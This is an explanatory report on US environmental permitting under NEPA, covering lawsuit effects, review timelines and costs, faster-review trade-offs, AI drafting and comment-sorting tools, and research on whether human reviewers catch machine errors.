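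This case counts as a win for the developer, but win rates don't show how much money a renewable project can lose while it waits for a ruling. Liu notes that delay can raise financing costs, trigger contract penalties and cause a company to miss tax incentives. This gives opponents a reason to ask for a halt to construction, and they did so in 47% of the federal cases Liu collected in which a developer was defending its permit.

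It is hard to know how much the lawsuits contributed to Cape Wind's failure, because large projects also lose investors for other reasons. If the lawsuits were decisive and the wind farm was a good idea, its opponents stopped a worthwhile project without finding an error that a court would correct.

### How a lawsuit affects later projects

A lawsuit over one project can also influence companies and officials not involved in it. Liu's study, the most detailed attempt to measure this effect, uses 1,009 court cases over environmental and land-use permits for wind farms, solar farms and transmission lines. The cases involve many laws besides NEPA and come from federal and state courts, although the records from state trial courts are incomplete.

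Liu first used grid-connection applications to track where companies proposed new wind and solar projects between 2010 and 2023. In an average month, a county had about a 3.07% chance of attracting a new project. Each earlier permit lawsuit in the county lowered that chance by 0.12 percentage points, or 4% of the average. Companies may see a past lawsuit as a sign that local people will fight the next project too.

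Precedents had the opposite effect. A precedent is a ruling, usually from a higher court, that settles how judges will interpret the law in later cases with similar facts. Each case that set a precedent in the county raised the chance of a new project by 0.25 percentage points. Liu reports this as a 9% increase, but it is closer to 8%. Because such a case also counts as a lawsuit, the net increase is about 0.13 points, or 4%.

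The evidence for deterrence is fairly weak. The effect is significant only at the 10% level, meaning there is up to a one-in-ten chance of seeing an effect this large if lawsuits had none. It also appears only when Liu separates the cases that set a precedent from the others. The combined effect of all lawsuits on new projects is close to zero. The result for precedents is statistically stronger.

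Liu then examined how officials respond to lawsuits, using 5,475 applications for a Clean Water Act permit that energy projects often need near rivers and wetlands. The Army Corps of Engineers, which issues these permits, took an average of 85 days to decide on an application. Each federal lawsuit over an energy permit in the same county during the previous year added about 21 days.

If the court also ruled against the permit, the Corps took a further 206 days, so an application that followed one such case would take about 227 days longer than usual. Officials were also much more likely to attach extra conditions to the new permit. The lawsuit did not have to involve the Corps, so the delay may reflect a general fear of being sued next.

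The figure of 206 days is uncertain, with a margin of error from about 72 to 341 days. Rulings against permits were rare, and at most about 110 of the 5,475 applications followed one. Liu also describes the ruling as a loss for the agency in one place and for the developer in another. The two usually lose together, because in more than three-quarters of the cases the developer was defending a permit the agency had granted. But when a developer sues over a refusal and loses, the agency wins.

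The delay could have other causes. Counties with recent lawsuits may have more fragile wetlands or more determined opponents, either of which could slow a permit on its own. Liu compares applications within the same Corps office and controls for project type and the office's backlog, which makes these explanations less likely but does not rule them out.

### Why a precedent can offset the delay

When a ruling against a permit also set a precedent, the extra delay almost disappeared. Liu estimates that the precedent cut about 220 days, slightly more than the 206-day delay, but adding the smaller separate effects of the lawsuit and the precedent gives a net delay of about two days. The 220-day estimate has a wide margin of error, from about 66 to 375 days, so the precedent may offset only part of the delay.

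This is probably because a precedent establishes what officials have to do. Suppose a trial judge cancels a permit for a power line because the agency surveyed a wetland in only one season. Officials handling the next application know that one season was not enough for that judge, but not whether two would be. Another judge might want four or object to something else, so the safe course is to study everything, which takes longer.

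If an appeals court then rules that the law requires surveys in spring and fall, officials can order only those two surveys and defend the next permit by showing that they followed the ruling. Developers can also plan the surveys before they apply.

A court case can benefit people who take no part in it. An appeal that holds up one wind farm for two years might save months on each of the next 20. Studies that record only who won and how long the case took include the two-year delay but not the time saved later.

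Liu argues that developers appeal too rarely because a company that appeals pays its own lawyers and bears the delay, while its competitors benefit from the clearer law for free. Only 35% of developers who lost in a lower federal court appealed, although appeals courts ruled for developers about 45% of the time. That success rate has the same weakness as other win rates. The developers who appealed probably had the best cases, so the others may have been right to give up.

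In Liu's computer simulation, letting developers recover 20% of their appeal costs increased the number of new projects by 6.1%, while cutting permitting costs by 20% increased it by 3.4%. These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions about how companies make decisions, but they suggest that reformers who focus only on preventing lawsuits may overlook a cheaper way to reduce uncertainty.

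A clearer rule does not always catch more errors. Liu measured how many projects companies proposed and how quickly officials issued permits, but not whether those permits contained fewer mistakes. A precedent can save time by explaining what a careful review must include, or by allowing agencies to leave things out, as the *Seven County* ruling did.

BAAJA could increase or reduce the number of precedents. NEPA suits now go straight to the federal appeals courts, where rulings are more likely to bind later cases. But fewer people can sue, and those who can have less reason to pay for a long case when winning will not stop the project.

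## What the procedures cost

Most projects that go through environmental review never end up in court, but review has costs for them too. The agency pays people to prepare the documents. The public waits for whatever the project would provide, such as electricity or a shorter drive to work. The builder may choose a more expensive design to satisfy opponents. Some companies may never propose a project because they expect these costs and delays. Researchers have good figures for how long reviews take but much weaker ones for the other costs.

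### How long an environmental impact statement takes

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) has the newest official government-wide figures. It covers 1,903 environmental impact statements. The median time from the notice of intent to the final statement was 2.2 years for those finished in 2024, down from 3.6 years in 2019. About 41% of the 2024 statements took two years or less, the limit Congress set in 2023.

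Yet Liscow writes that a review takes more than four years on average. His figure is higher partly because he relies on older reviews, but mainly because it is an average rather than a median. The median time to the record of decision, which comes a few months after the final statement, was 2.5 years for 2021–2024, and the average was 3.8. For 2010–2018, the median was 3.5 years and the average was 4.5.

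A few very slow reviews pull the average up. If five reviews take 1, 2, 2, 3 and 11 years, the median is 2 years and the average is 3.8. In the council's data, 542 statements took two years or less, while 15 took between 13 and 14 years. As the council argues, the median better reflects what a typical applicant will experience. But the total time the public waits for all these projects depends on the average.

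Both figures count only the time after the notice of intent, so an agency that faces a deadline can shorten the official review by doing more of the work beforehand. They also leave out unfinished reviews, even one that began in 2015.

There is no newer official median, but there are signs that reviews have become faster. The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) reports that agencies have adopted 195 categorical exclusions since January 2025, and that the Department of the Interior can use emergency procedures to approve some energy and mining projects in under 28 days. According to E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump’s fossil energy permitting sprint*, energy developers have told the head of a permitting group that they reach the draft stage 30 to 50 percent faster. The NRC, which regulates nuclear power, finished its review of a new reactor in Wyoming in 17 months.

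Agencies can also save time by reviewing a whole program once and then building on that review for each project. Zapatka and Landau found that low-carbon energy impact statements that built on an earlier program review took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 days for standard ones. The sample was small, and the 593 days do not include the time spent on the program review.

### Longer documents and what they cost to write

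Impact statements have also grown. Liscow reports that their average length rose from around 400 pages in the late 1970s to around 1,700 today, including appendices. The Council on Environmental Quality (2020) found that draft statements from the mid-2010s averaged 575 pages, with a median of 397. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Federal Permitting Under FAST-41* gives a median of 447 pages for final statements. It adds that some early statements had fewer than ten pages and that the risk of lawsuits is considered a key reason for the growth.

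The 2023 page limits seem to have had a modest effect. Zapatka and Landau found that the median length of energy statements fell from 260 pages to 212, though 35% of the newer statements still exceeded 300 pages, the limit for the most complex proposals. They counted every 500 words as a page and left out appendices, maps and tables, so their figures cannot be compared with the 447 pages above. The figures also do not show whether agencies moved material into the appendices.

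Writing an environmental impact statement costs little compared with building a large project. The Department of Energy spent $220 million on contractors for 38 statements between 2003 and 2012, or about $5.8 million each, not counting its own staff's time. That would be about 0.6% of the budget of a $1 billion project. The figure covers only one department, and most agencies don't track these costs. In December 2025 the House passed a bill that would require yearly reports on them, according to The Lobby News' *Studying NEPA’s Impact on Projects Act*.

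### How much of the wait is due to NEPA

*Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation* gives the most detailed support for the defenders' reply that much of the waiting has other causes. Ruple, Pleune and Heiny studied more than 41,000 decisions that the Forest Service completed between 2004 and 2020, at all three levels of review. They tested how well the level of review, the activities involved, the region and the year a decision began predicted how long it took.

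Together, these facts explained only 25% of the variation. Impact statements usually took longer than assessments, and assessments longer than exclusions, but there were many exceptions, including a surprising number of exclusions that took longer than the median assessment. Moving a project to a lighter level of review may therefore save less time than reformers expect.

Ruple and colleagues then looked more closely at three slow kinds of work: land exchanges, oil projects and forest plans. They found that the causes of delay included shortages of staff and expertise, unstable funding, market changes and the requirements of other laws. They recommend giving agencies more capacity instead of cutting the analysis. They also cite a survey in which officials at the Forest Service and two federal departments blamed factors outside the NEPA process for 68% to 84% of delays.

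Practitioners give similar answers. *Practitioner Perspectives on NEPA Implementation and Permitting Reform* (Ruple, 2026) reports early results from a survey of people who work on reviews, most of them consultants. Respondents named late or inadequate coordination between agencies as the leading cause of delay. For hardrock mines, Ruple adds, congressional auditors found that the leading causes included poor mine plans, limited agency resources and changes that companies made partway through.

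Agencies' explanations for missing the 2023 deadlines also support the defenders. The Council on Environmental Quality (2025) told Congress that agencies had reported missing the deadline for 153 environmental assessments and two impact statements in two years, and it attached a list with the reason for each. Nine health and community projects stalled because the organizations receiving federal money had not sent their documents or had stopped replying. Developers of five apartment projects each took six months or more to submit a final application. In many other entries, the reasons include heavy workloads, staff departures, or consultations under the Endangered Species Act.

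Agencies wrote these explanations themselves and have little reason to blame their own procedures. They also reported voluntarily. The Department of the Interior, which includes BLM, does not appear in the list, so it either missed no deadlines or reported none.

Some entries do show that review and public opposition take time. In one road project, officials had to work through more than 3,000 comments and decide whether they needed a full environmental impact statement. The longest delay involves a real power line near McClellanville, South Carolina, whose review began in 2005 and was still unfinished 20 years later. The agency says it conducted several studies of alternative routes largely because the public opposed crossing the Santee Delta.

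The 25% figure is the share of the variation in decision times that the model explained, not the share of the delay that NEPA caused. Every decision in the study went through NEPA, so if the act added six months to each one, those months would not show up as variation between them. The unexplained 75% could also include parts of the NEPA process that the model did not measure, such as the number of public comments. Ruple and colleagues list fear of lawsuits among the causes of delay.

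NEPA can also contribute to delays blamed on "staffing" or "applicants' changes." A shortage of biologists delays a project only if the project needs a biologist's report. And an applicant may change its design because of what a review finds, as a Florida water agency did when it revised plans for a storage basin to reduce harm to endangered species. Congress could shorten the wait without losing the check by hiring more biologists instead of requiring fewer reports.

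### What a delay is worth

Suppose the imagined power line would be worth $1 billion if construction began today. This is its net value: all its benefits minus all its costs, including harm to wildlife and neighbors. People generally value a benefit less if they have to wait for it, and economists express this with a discount rate. At a rate of 5%, $105 next year is worth $100 today. If review delays the line by 4.5 years, its value today is

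$1 billion ÷ 1.05^4.5 ≈ $803 million

The delay therefore costs about $197 million, far more than the documents do. To make up for it, the review would have to raise the project's net value at the start of construction from $1 billion to about $1.25 billion. The table shows how the result depends on the discount rate and the length of the delay. The 4.5-year figure is the older official average, and the 2.2-year figure is the median for 2024.

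| Delay due to review | Discount rate | Loss in today's value | Improvement needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 years | 5% | $197 million | 25% |
| 4.5 years | 7% | $262 million | 36% |
| 2.2 years | 5% | $102 million | 11% |
| 2.2 years | 7% | $138 million | 16% |

A 25% improvement is a lot to expect from a review. Ruple and Capone found that forecast emissions from oil and gas projects fell by at least 23%, but emissions are only one part of a project's net value, so this finding doesn't show a 25% improvement overall. A review could easily achieve that, however, by preventing one very expensive mistake, such as routing the line through an area where fires would repeatedly destroy it.

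The calculation assumes that a delay pushes all the project's costs and benefits back by the same number of years without changing their inflation-adjusted amounts. The loss is smaller if growing demand for electricity makes the line worth more when it opens later, and larger if the old line is failing.

The calculation also assumes that review causes the whole delay. If the company would have needed three years anyway to obtain other permits and financing, the review adds only 1.5 years. The extra loss is then about $61 million at 5%, and an improvement of about 8% would cover it. The result therefore depends heavily on what causes the delay, which is disputed.

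Finally, the example assumes the line is worth building. If it would do $1 billion more harm than good, the same 4.5-year delay would save the public $197 million, even if nobody found out what was wrong with the plan.

### Why interstate highways became three times as expensive

An agency or company can also choose a costlier design to try to avoid opposition. The best evidence on this comes from the interstate highways. Brooks and Liscow (2021), in *Infrastructure Costs*, digitized decades of state spending records and matched them with the miles that opened in each period. In 2016 dollars, a new mile cost about $8.5 million in 1958–1963. By the mid-1980s, the cost had risen by about $16 million, roughly tripling.

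They first checked the ordinary explanations. The increase was almost the same after they adjusted for slopes, water and population density, so it probably wasn't mainly a result of states leaving the most difficult miles until last. Wages and material prices rose far less than the cost of a mile. Land could not explain much either, since land and early engineering together made up less than a fifth of spending in most years, and their share was falling.

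States seem to have built more elaborate roads over time. They put up almost no noise walls before the early 1970s, then built more each year. Routes also became more winding, and a larger share of miles had elevated sections.

Brooks and Liscow then estimated how much of the increase other changes could explain. For example, they took the relationship between income and highway costs before 1970 and calculated how much costs would have risen afterwards if that relationship had stayed the same. The table shows the results after adjusting for geography.

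| What changed after 1970 | Share of the cost increase it accounts for |
|---|---|
| Construction wages | 6% |
| Family income | 31% |
| Home values | 51% |
| Income and home values together | 53% |
| Court cases about land use | 38% |
| Income, home values and court cases together | 65% |

Richer states may also have had more court cases, so the shares overlap and cannot be added together. The paper's introduction gives a lower share for court cases, about a quarter.

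Brooks and Liscow found no statistically significant link between income and highway cost before 1970. Afterwards there was one, and it grew stronger. By the late 1970s, an increase in family income of about $9,000 was associated with an extra $7.3 million per mile. This change is hard to explain only by richer people wanting better highways and being willing to pay for them. Brooks and Liscow think people with money became able to get more expensive designs through the rise of "citizen voice", meaning the new laws, court rulings and citizens' groups that gave people more influence over government projects.

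Interstate 696, the suburban Detroit highway mentioned earlier, illustrates the idea. Michigan built the first part in the 1960s with little opposition. The second part, built in the 1980s, cost three times as much. It would have split a largely Jewish community, and residents fought it for decades, partly in court. The state eventually hired a rabbi as a consultant, built the road below ground level, and added noise walls, footpaths and the plazas.

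The evidence that highways cost more in richer areas is indirect, because the spending records cover whole states rather than particular neighborhoods. Brooks and Liscow therefore compared costs per mile across states and periods in which new highways ran through richer or poorer areas. They also measured lawsuits broadly, counting every court case that mentions "land use," whether or not it involved a highway.

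The findings do not show that NEPA caused the increase, although costs began to climb at about the time it took effect in 1970. Brooks and Liscow count at least 11 important federal laws from the late 1960s to the mid-1970s that required the government to consider citizens' concerns, and many states passed their own. In 1971, the Supreme Court made it easier to challenge agencies' decisions in court. Environmental groups and homeowners were also becoming better organized. These changes reached the whole country within a few years, so there are no unaffected states to use as a comparison. Some highways that opened in the early 1970s must have been designed before NEPA existed.

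Federal funding probably made costly concessions easier. The federal government paid 90% of the cost of an interstate, so a state that added $10 million in noise walls usually paid only $1 million. This share did not change in 1970, so it cannot by itself explain the increase, but it may explain why states gave in so readily. A private company that has to pay for its own power line would have more reason to refuse such concessions.

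Wiebe (2025), in *Infrastructure costs*, repeated the analysis with the original data and code and found that the results held up, so the increase is well established. The evidence on the role of citizen voice is still "suggestive," as Brooks and Liscow described it, and nobody has isolated NEPA's share. Some of the extra money bought quieter neighborhoods for people who live beside sunken highways with noise walls, but the study did not measure what that was worth to them.

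### American costs compared with other countries

Urban transit costs about three times as much to build in the United States as in other rich and middle-income countries, according to estimates that Liscow cites. The comparison does not identify the cause. Almost every country has some form of environmental assessment, so requiring one cannot explain the gap. American enforcement of the requirement through lawsuits might explain part of it, as might differences in how governments hire contractors or how many planning staff they employ.

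International evidence on highways is more limited. Brooks and Liscow found no foreign project in any period that cost as much per mile as American interstates did in the mid-1980s. But most of their foreign figures were for single projects in developing countries, and only two dated from before 1990.

### Projects that nobody proposes

The hardest cost to measure is the loss of projects that companies never propose, which IFP calls the "invisible graveyard." Suppose a solar company expects a project to be worth $100 million if it can build at once, but must spend $65 million on land and studies before it learns how long the review will take. It thinks two years and ten years are equally likely, and it discounts future money at 10% a year. In today's money, the project is worth about $83 million with a two-year review and $39 million with a ten-year review. The average is about $61 million,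 less than the company must spend, so it doesn't apply. It would apply if the agency promised a review of four years or less.

If permitting costs kept a project from being proposed, no impact statement or court record would mention it. The closest thing to an estimate of this effect is Liu's simulation, in which lower permitting costs led to slightly more new projects, though a careful review might rightly have discouraged some of them.

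## What is missed when environmental review is speeded up

Much of the burden of review comes from waiting, so the obvious remedy is to do the same review faster. It is hard to test whether the faster review would find the same things, because nobody reviews one project twice at different speeds. Ruple and Capone studied 16 land-use plans mainly to see whether review made the plans more protective, but one comparison in their study comes closest to such a test.

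### Three drafts that BLM had to supplement

For three of the 16 plans, the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) had to add a supplement because the draft's analysis was flawed or the draft left something out. Ruple and Capone compared the timing of these three plans with that of the other 13.

| Average number of days | Three supplemented plans | Thirteen other plans |
|---|---|---|
| From notice of intent to draft | 977 | 1,420 |
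| From draft to final decision | 1,571 | 764 |
| Total | 2,548 | 2,184 |

BLM finished the three drafts 31% faster than the others, but then took about twice as long to get from draft to decision. It saved 443 days on the drafts and lost 806 afterward, so these plans took 17% longer overall.

The late finish is not surprising, since a supplement is one more document to prepare. In an earlier study cited by Ruple and Capone, deWitt and deWitt found that supplementation added an average of 835 days. The drafts with defects, however, were the ones BLM had prepared quickly (p = 0.03).

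One of the three was the plan for the Price area in Utah, whose draft left out four places that BLM should have considered for special protection. Ruple and Capone suggest that the public's criticisms of a draft may be well founded, especially when an agency has prepared it hastily. In the statement they quote, BLM does not blame haste for the omission, though hurried people do make this kind of mistake.

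Three cases are too few to settle the matter, as Ruple and Capone acknowledge. The published averages and ranges imply that the three supplemented drafts took 778, about 967 and 1,186 days. BLM finished another draft in 935 days and never had to supplement it, so two of the three fastest drafts needed a supplement. If speed made no difference, there would still be about a 7% chance that at least two of the three supplemented drafts would be among the three fastest.

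Closer scrutiny, rather than haste, may also explain why more omissions were found in the hurried plans. BLM may have hurried the plans that oil companies were most impatient for, and opponents may have checked those plans most closely. The other 13 drafts may have contained omissions that nobody noticed.

The comparison also depends on BLM having published its drafts. If BLM had not published the Price draft, it might have approved the plan two years sooner with the four places still missing. The plan would then have looked like a successful fast review.

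### Faster agencies and lawsuits

Hasty reviews might also be more likely to lead to lawsuits. Ruple and Race found that agencies that spent longer on their environmental impact statements (EISs) tended to face fewer suits, though the pattern was not statistically significant. They used a ratio that equals 1 when an agency's share of lawsuits matches its share of statements. The Federal Highway Administration took a median of 6.9 years and had a ratio of 0.3, while the Forest Service took 2.9 years and had a ratio of 1.4. But the Department of Energy took only 2.7 years and had a ratio of 0.7.

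Ruple and Race warn that agencies that prepare reviews faster could lose all the saved time in court, because the median NEPA case lasts 23 months. If an agency cut a year from every review and each lawsuit delayed a project by 23 months, hurrying would save time on average unless it raised the chance of a lawsuit by more than 52 percentage points. Opponents sued over 28% of the large energy and transport projects in Bennon and Wilson's study, so the rate would have to rise to about 80%. The warning is even weaker now that a court can no longer stop a project over a flawed NEPA review.

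### Deadlines, page limits and reused reviews

Zapatka and Landau found that the page limits Congress set in 2023 have barely changed the typical length of energy-related environmental assessments, probably because most were already short enough. Of these assessments, 83% now meet the 75-page limit, but only 32% of impact statements are within the normal limit of 150 pages, and 35% exceed even the 300-page limit for the most complex proposals.

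Nobody yet knows whether the shorter statements miss more. Zapatka and Landau did not assess the quality of the documents or whether agencies met the new deadlines, and they say more reviews begun after the 2023 act need to finish before anyone can judge. A useful test would compare how often agencies had to supplement their drafts before and after the act.

Tiering means basing a project's review on an earlier review of a whole program. The median time for a tiered impact statement was 494 days shorter than for a standard one. A program review took a median of 914 days, so on these figures two tiered statements would save more time than the program review took. Tiered environmental assessments, however, took longer than ordinary ones (734 days against 421), so they save time only when they replace a full impact statement. Only 12% of the assessments and statements for low-carbon energy were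 program reviews or tiered reviews.

Tiering avoids repeating work, so it does not necessarily mean less scrutiny. But a mistake in the program review can pass into every project that relies on it. Ruple and Capone point out that a land-use plan covering millions of acres is too coarse to show many small features. If such a plan missed a wetland on the route of the imagined power line, BLM would find it only by looking again at the project stage. An agency can also rely on an earlier review that does not fit the new project, as BLM apparently did when it used a solar plant's review to approve a data center in Nevada.

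### Reviews in 14 or 28 days

In April 2025, the Department of the Interior, which includes BLM, announced that it would speed up reviews much more drastically. Citing President Trump's declaration of an energy emergency, it said it would complete environmental assessments in about 14 days instead of up to a year, and full EISs in about 28 days. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* reports that the 14-day reviews involve no public comment and that the department can choose whether to allow comment on the 28-day reviews. The procedures cover critical minerals and fuels such as oil, gas, coal and uranium, but exclude wind and solar power, according to E&E News' *‘Russian roulette’*.

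When the department does take comments, it may allow about 10 days instead of the usual 45, as E&E News' *Interior plan slashes environmental reviews to 1 month* reported. The retired test pilot who found the errors in the oyster study had a 1,500-page draft to read. He would have had to read about 33 pages a day to finish in 45 days and 150 pages a day to finish in 10, and he also needed time to check the calculations and write his comment.

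The shorter schedule also limits what the agency itself can learn. A 28-day review leaves no time for a year-long bird survey, so the agency has to rely on existing information. That may be enough for a new well in a heavily studied oil field, but it is riskier in a place nobody has surveyed.

The procedures may also be open to legal challenge. Columbia Law School's *Interior Clears a Path for Fossil Fuel Development without Environmental Review* (2025) notes that Interior's regulations allow emergency arrangements only for actions needed to control an emergency's immediate impacts. It argues that the declared energy emergency has no immediate impacts.

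In June 2025, the Interior Department approved an expansion of about 50 million tons at the Bull Mountains coal mine in Montana without publishing a draft environmental impact statement. Earthjustice's *Interior Approves Expansion for Lawless Montana Coal Mine Without Public Review* says that the department cited the energy emergency, although most of the coal will go to Japan and South Korea. Environmental groups sued in March 2026. According to the National Law Review, they allege that officials took no public input after the scoping stage at the start of the review.

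The suit is weak evidence that speed caused mistakes. People had been fighting over the mine in court for years, so opponents might have sued after a slow review too. The complaint, which Earthjustice (2026) published, gives only the opponents' side. A ruling that Interior skipped a required step would not show that a draft would have revealed a harm nobody had considered or changed Interior's decision.

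### Reviews without a published draft

In July 2025, the Departments of Energy, the Interior and Agriculture also adopted procedures that make it optional to show the public a draft environmental review, a change that Clean Air Task Force's *Rolling back NEPA puts clean energy progress—and public trust—at risk* (2025) criticizes. The Bureau of Land Management has since stopped taking comments on some draft impact statements, ending a 46-year practice, according to Georgetown Law's *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum’s DOI*. E&E News' *Interior claws back NEPA regs* reports that Interior's final rule still requires the agency to invite comment when it begins an impact statement.

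The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a similar rule in June 2026, under which the agency would have to invite comments only on its notice of intent and would not have to answer them. The attorneys general of 13 states and the District of Columbia object that the public has very little information at that stage, because the agency has not yet analyzed any effects (California Attorney General, *Comments of Attorneys General*, 2026).

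Early comments can still catch foreseeable omissions. Before the Department of Energy began writing, a forester who knew the area around Los Alamos could have told it to study wildfire. Someone who knew the Price area could have named the four missing places. But errors in the analysis only become visible in a draft. Nobody could have found the oyster study's mathematical errors earlier, because the calculations did not exist yet.

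The new permitting law, BAAJA, may make this problem worse. It lets people sue only over issues they raised during the comment period. If the only comment period comes before the analysis, a resident cannot point out a mistake in it in time. It isn't yet clear how courts will treat such cases.

In December 2025, the Center for Biological Diversity and the Sierra Club asked a federal court in California to throw out the Interior Department's version of the new procedures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Interior’s Environmental Review Process is Unlawful, Groups Say* (2025).

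These changes will also make the effects of speed harder to measure. If agencies publish fewer drafts, commenters will find fewer defects and agencies will write fewer supplements, even if the analysis gets worse. Court rulings may also become a weaker guide to errors. As Waters notes, the Supreme Court reaffirmed in *Seven County* that judges owe agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of an EIS. Judges who used to examine reviews more strictly may now uphold some they would have rejected. A fall in supplements and lost cases over the next few years would therefore not show that fast reviews are accurate.

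### AI systems that draft impact statements

AI could instead save time by speeding up the paperwork without shortening the comment period. The main federal effort is PermitAI, which the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory runs with money from the Department of Energy. Its researchers gathered more than 120,000 NEPA documents into a computer-searchable collection called NEPATEC, which Zapatka and Landau used for their study. The laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) describes related tools that help officials search old reviews and process public comments.

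*DraftNEPABench*, by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, tested whether AI can write parts of an impact statement. Nineteen specialists prepared 102 tasks based on published statements. Each task included instructions and an average of six reference documents. The researchers gave the tasks to three coding agents, AI systems that can plan work, search files and revise their own output. Each agent averaged 8 to 14 minutes per section.

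The drafts were clearer than they were accurate. On a scale from 1 to 5, AI judges gave the best agent, Claude Code, 4.5 for clarity and 3.5 for accuracy. Specialists who graded drafts for 25 of the tasks gave it 4.1 for accuracy, but they saw only each agent's best attempt, as chosen by the AI judges. The specialists thought some of Claude Code's drafts were at least as good as the published text. Some drafts from another agent, Codex, needed more work than it would have taken to write the section without AI. The tests used models from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

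OpenAI (2026), which makes Codex and helped design the test, estimates that the agents could save 1 to 5 hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of drafting time. If drafting took up half of a 2.2-year review, a 15% saving would shorten the review by about two months. Even if AI drafted everything instantly, the other half of the review would remain. OpenAI nevertheless expects average approval times to fall from months to weeks.

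Better writing would not fix the most important errors here. The specialists chose the reference documents, so an agent could do well by summarizing them correctly. If an agent had drafted the Los Alamos statement from the screening that rated a major wildfire implausible, it could have described that screening perfectly and still left out the fire. OpenAI concedes that models may not point out incomplete or outdated sources unless told to.

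### AI systems that sort public comments

Sorting comments affects scrutiny more directly, because an official may never read what the software leaves out. In *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines*, Raab, Nally and colleagues (2025) tested a PermitAI tool called CommentNEPA on 1,616 letters about four past federal actions, including a solar energy plan and a nuclear plant's license renewal. The tool lists the concerns in each letter, supports them with quotations and sorts them into categories such as water or noise. They compared its results with the work human experts had done for the official reviews.

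The experts had also marked about 74% of the sentences the tool quoted. But the tool quoted only 23% of the sentences the experts had marked, and it found about half of the categories they had identified in each letter. It quoted a smaller share of the marked sentences in longer letters.

These figures may make the tool look worse than it is. It is meant to pick the best quotations for each concern, while some experts mark whole passages, so Raab and colleagues say the two are not directly comparable. They also ran the tool without the human feedback it was designed to use. They leave open whether the tool loses critical information, especially from longer documents.

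An AI tool that reads public comments may miss some concerns, but it is unlikely to miss a popular complaint. Suppose the tool has a 50% chance of detecting a concern each time it appears. If 20 people write separately about noise, the chance that it misses all of them is less than one in a million. If only one person reports that the floodplain map is wrong, the chance of missing it is 50%. Catching an error may depend on a single letter like that, and a technical letter is likely to be long. An agency could use the tool to group similar letters but still have a person read every long or unusual one.

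### Invented citations

AI systems can also add mistakes of their own, and are known to invent sources. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports a federal judge's finding that the US health department had based a teenage pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist. This wasn't an environmental review, and false citations do not prove that anyone used AI, but the case shows that such mistakes can get through an agency's internal checks. A clerk or a simple program could catch them without a lawsuit by looking up every reference, which would take a day.

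It is too early to say how judges will treat environmental reviews written with AI. Saren (2025) asks in *Using AI in NEPA Review* whether impact statements written this way would survive in court. Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn regulations that agencies prepare with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

### Saving time on writing or on scrutiny

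Whether AI weakens a review depends on which work it replaces. If a Bureau of Land Management biologist has already surveyed a power line's route, she loses little by letting software format the results and write the background. But a specialist who writes a section herself may notice conflicting or missing surveys that she might overlook if she only skimmed a fluent AI draft.

AI could also add scrutiny. Before BLM published a draft, it could have one system recheck every calculation and another look for effects that similar projects had caused. Neither DraftNEPABench nor the CommentNEPA test measured whether a system could find mistakes in a finished impact statement. A test of this could use old drafts with known errors, such as the oyster study, provided the system had not already seen the corrections.

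Dropping public comment removes scrutiny and may save little time. A 45-day comment period is about 6% of a 2.2-year review, although officials need more time to read and answer the comments. The PermitAI team also plans to offer search tools to the public, which might let a volunteer check a 1,500-page draft in ten days, but only if the agency publishes it.

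## Whether people asked to approve AI decisions catch mistakes

A BLM specialist who signs off an AI-written draft and a caseworker who confirms a refusal both decide whether to accept an answer that a machine has already produced. Approval can prevent every wrong decision only if the reviewer notices every mistake, and most of the evidence suggests that reviewers miss many.

### Automation bias

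Researchers worried about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, long before today's AI systems. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate a task because people do it unreliably, then ask a person to watch the machine, which people also do poorly. That person also gets less practice at the task, so they are less able to take over when the machine fails.

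In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and others had only their instruments. Those with the aid missed more events, because they tended not to notice a problem unless the aid announced it. They also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate. A caseworker could similarly overlook an overpayment that the system did not flag, or confirm a refusal even though the payslip in front of her shows it is wrong.

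Modern AI tools can put people in the same position. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that designers often automate a person's decision when they mean to support it. If the software does the analysis and recommends an answer, the person is left to make sense of that answer.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. Drawing on research into human oversight, he argued that people cannot do what most of these policies expect, so the policies give false assurance. An agency can adopt a faulty system because a person will supervise it, and then blame that person when it fails. Green would require an agency to submit evidence that its form of oversight works for public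 review before it uses the system.

If Green is right, a weak check can be worse than none, because without it the agency might never have adopted the system. But if the agency would have adopted the system anyway, even a reviewer who catches one mistake in ten does some good, as long as she corrects more mistakes than she creates.

### People and AI systems working together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on whether people improve an AI system's decisions. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people and the AI system did separately and together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person saw the system's output and made the final decision.

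The experiments used different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the 370 results to a common measure called Hedges' g. It gives the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary. A negative g means the combination of humans and AI did worse than what it was compared with.

| People and AI together, compared with | Experiments included | Hedges' g |
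|---|---|---|
| The better of the two alone | All | −0.23 |
| The better of the two alone | Those where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The better of the two alone | Those where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two alone | Those about choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two alone | Those about creating something, such as a text | +0.19 |
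| People alone | All | +0.64 |

If results follow a bell curve, a g of −0.23 means that the average human-AI combination performed at about the 41st percentile of results for the better of the two working alone. This is a small loss, and results varied widely between experiments. The gain for creative tasks was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and it wouldn't apply to approving a decision, which is a decision task because the reviewer has to choose between set options.

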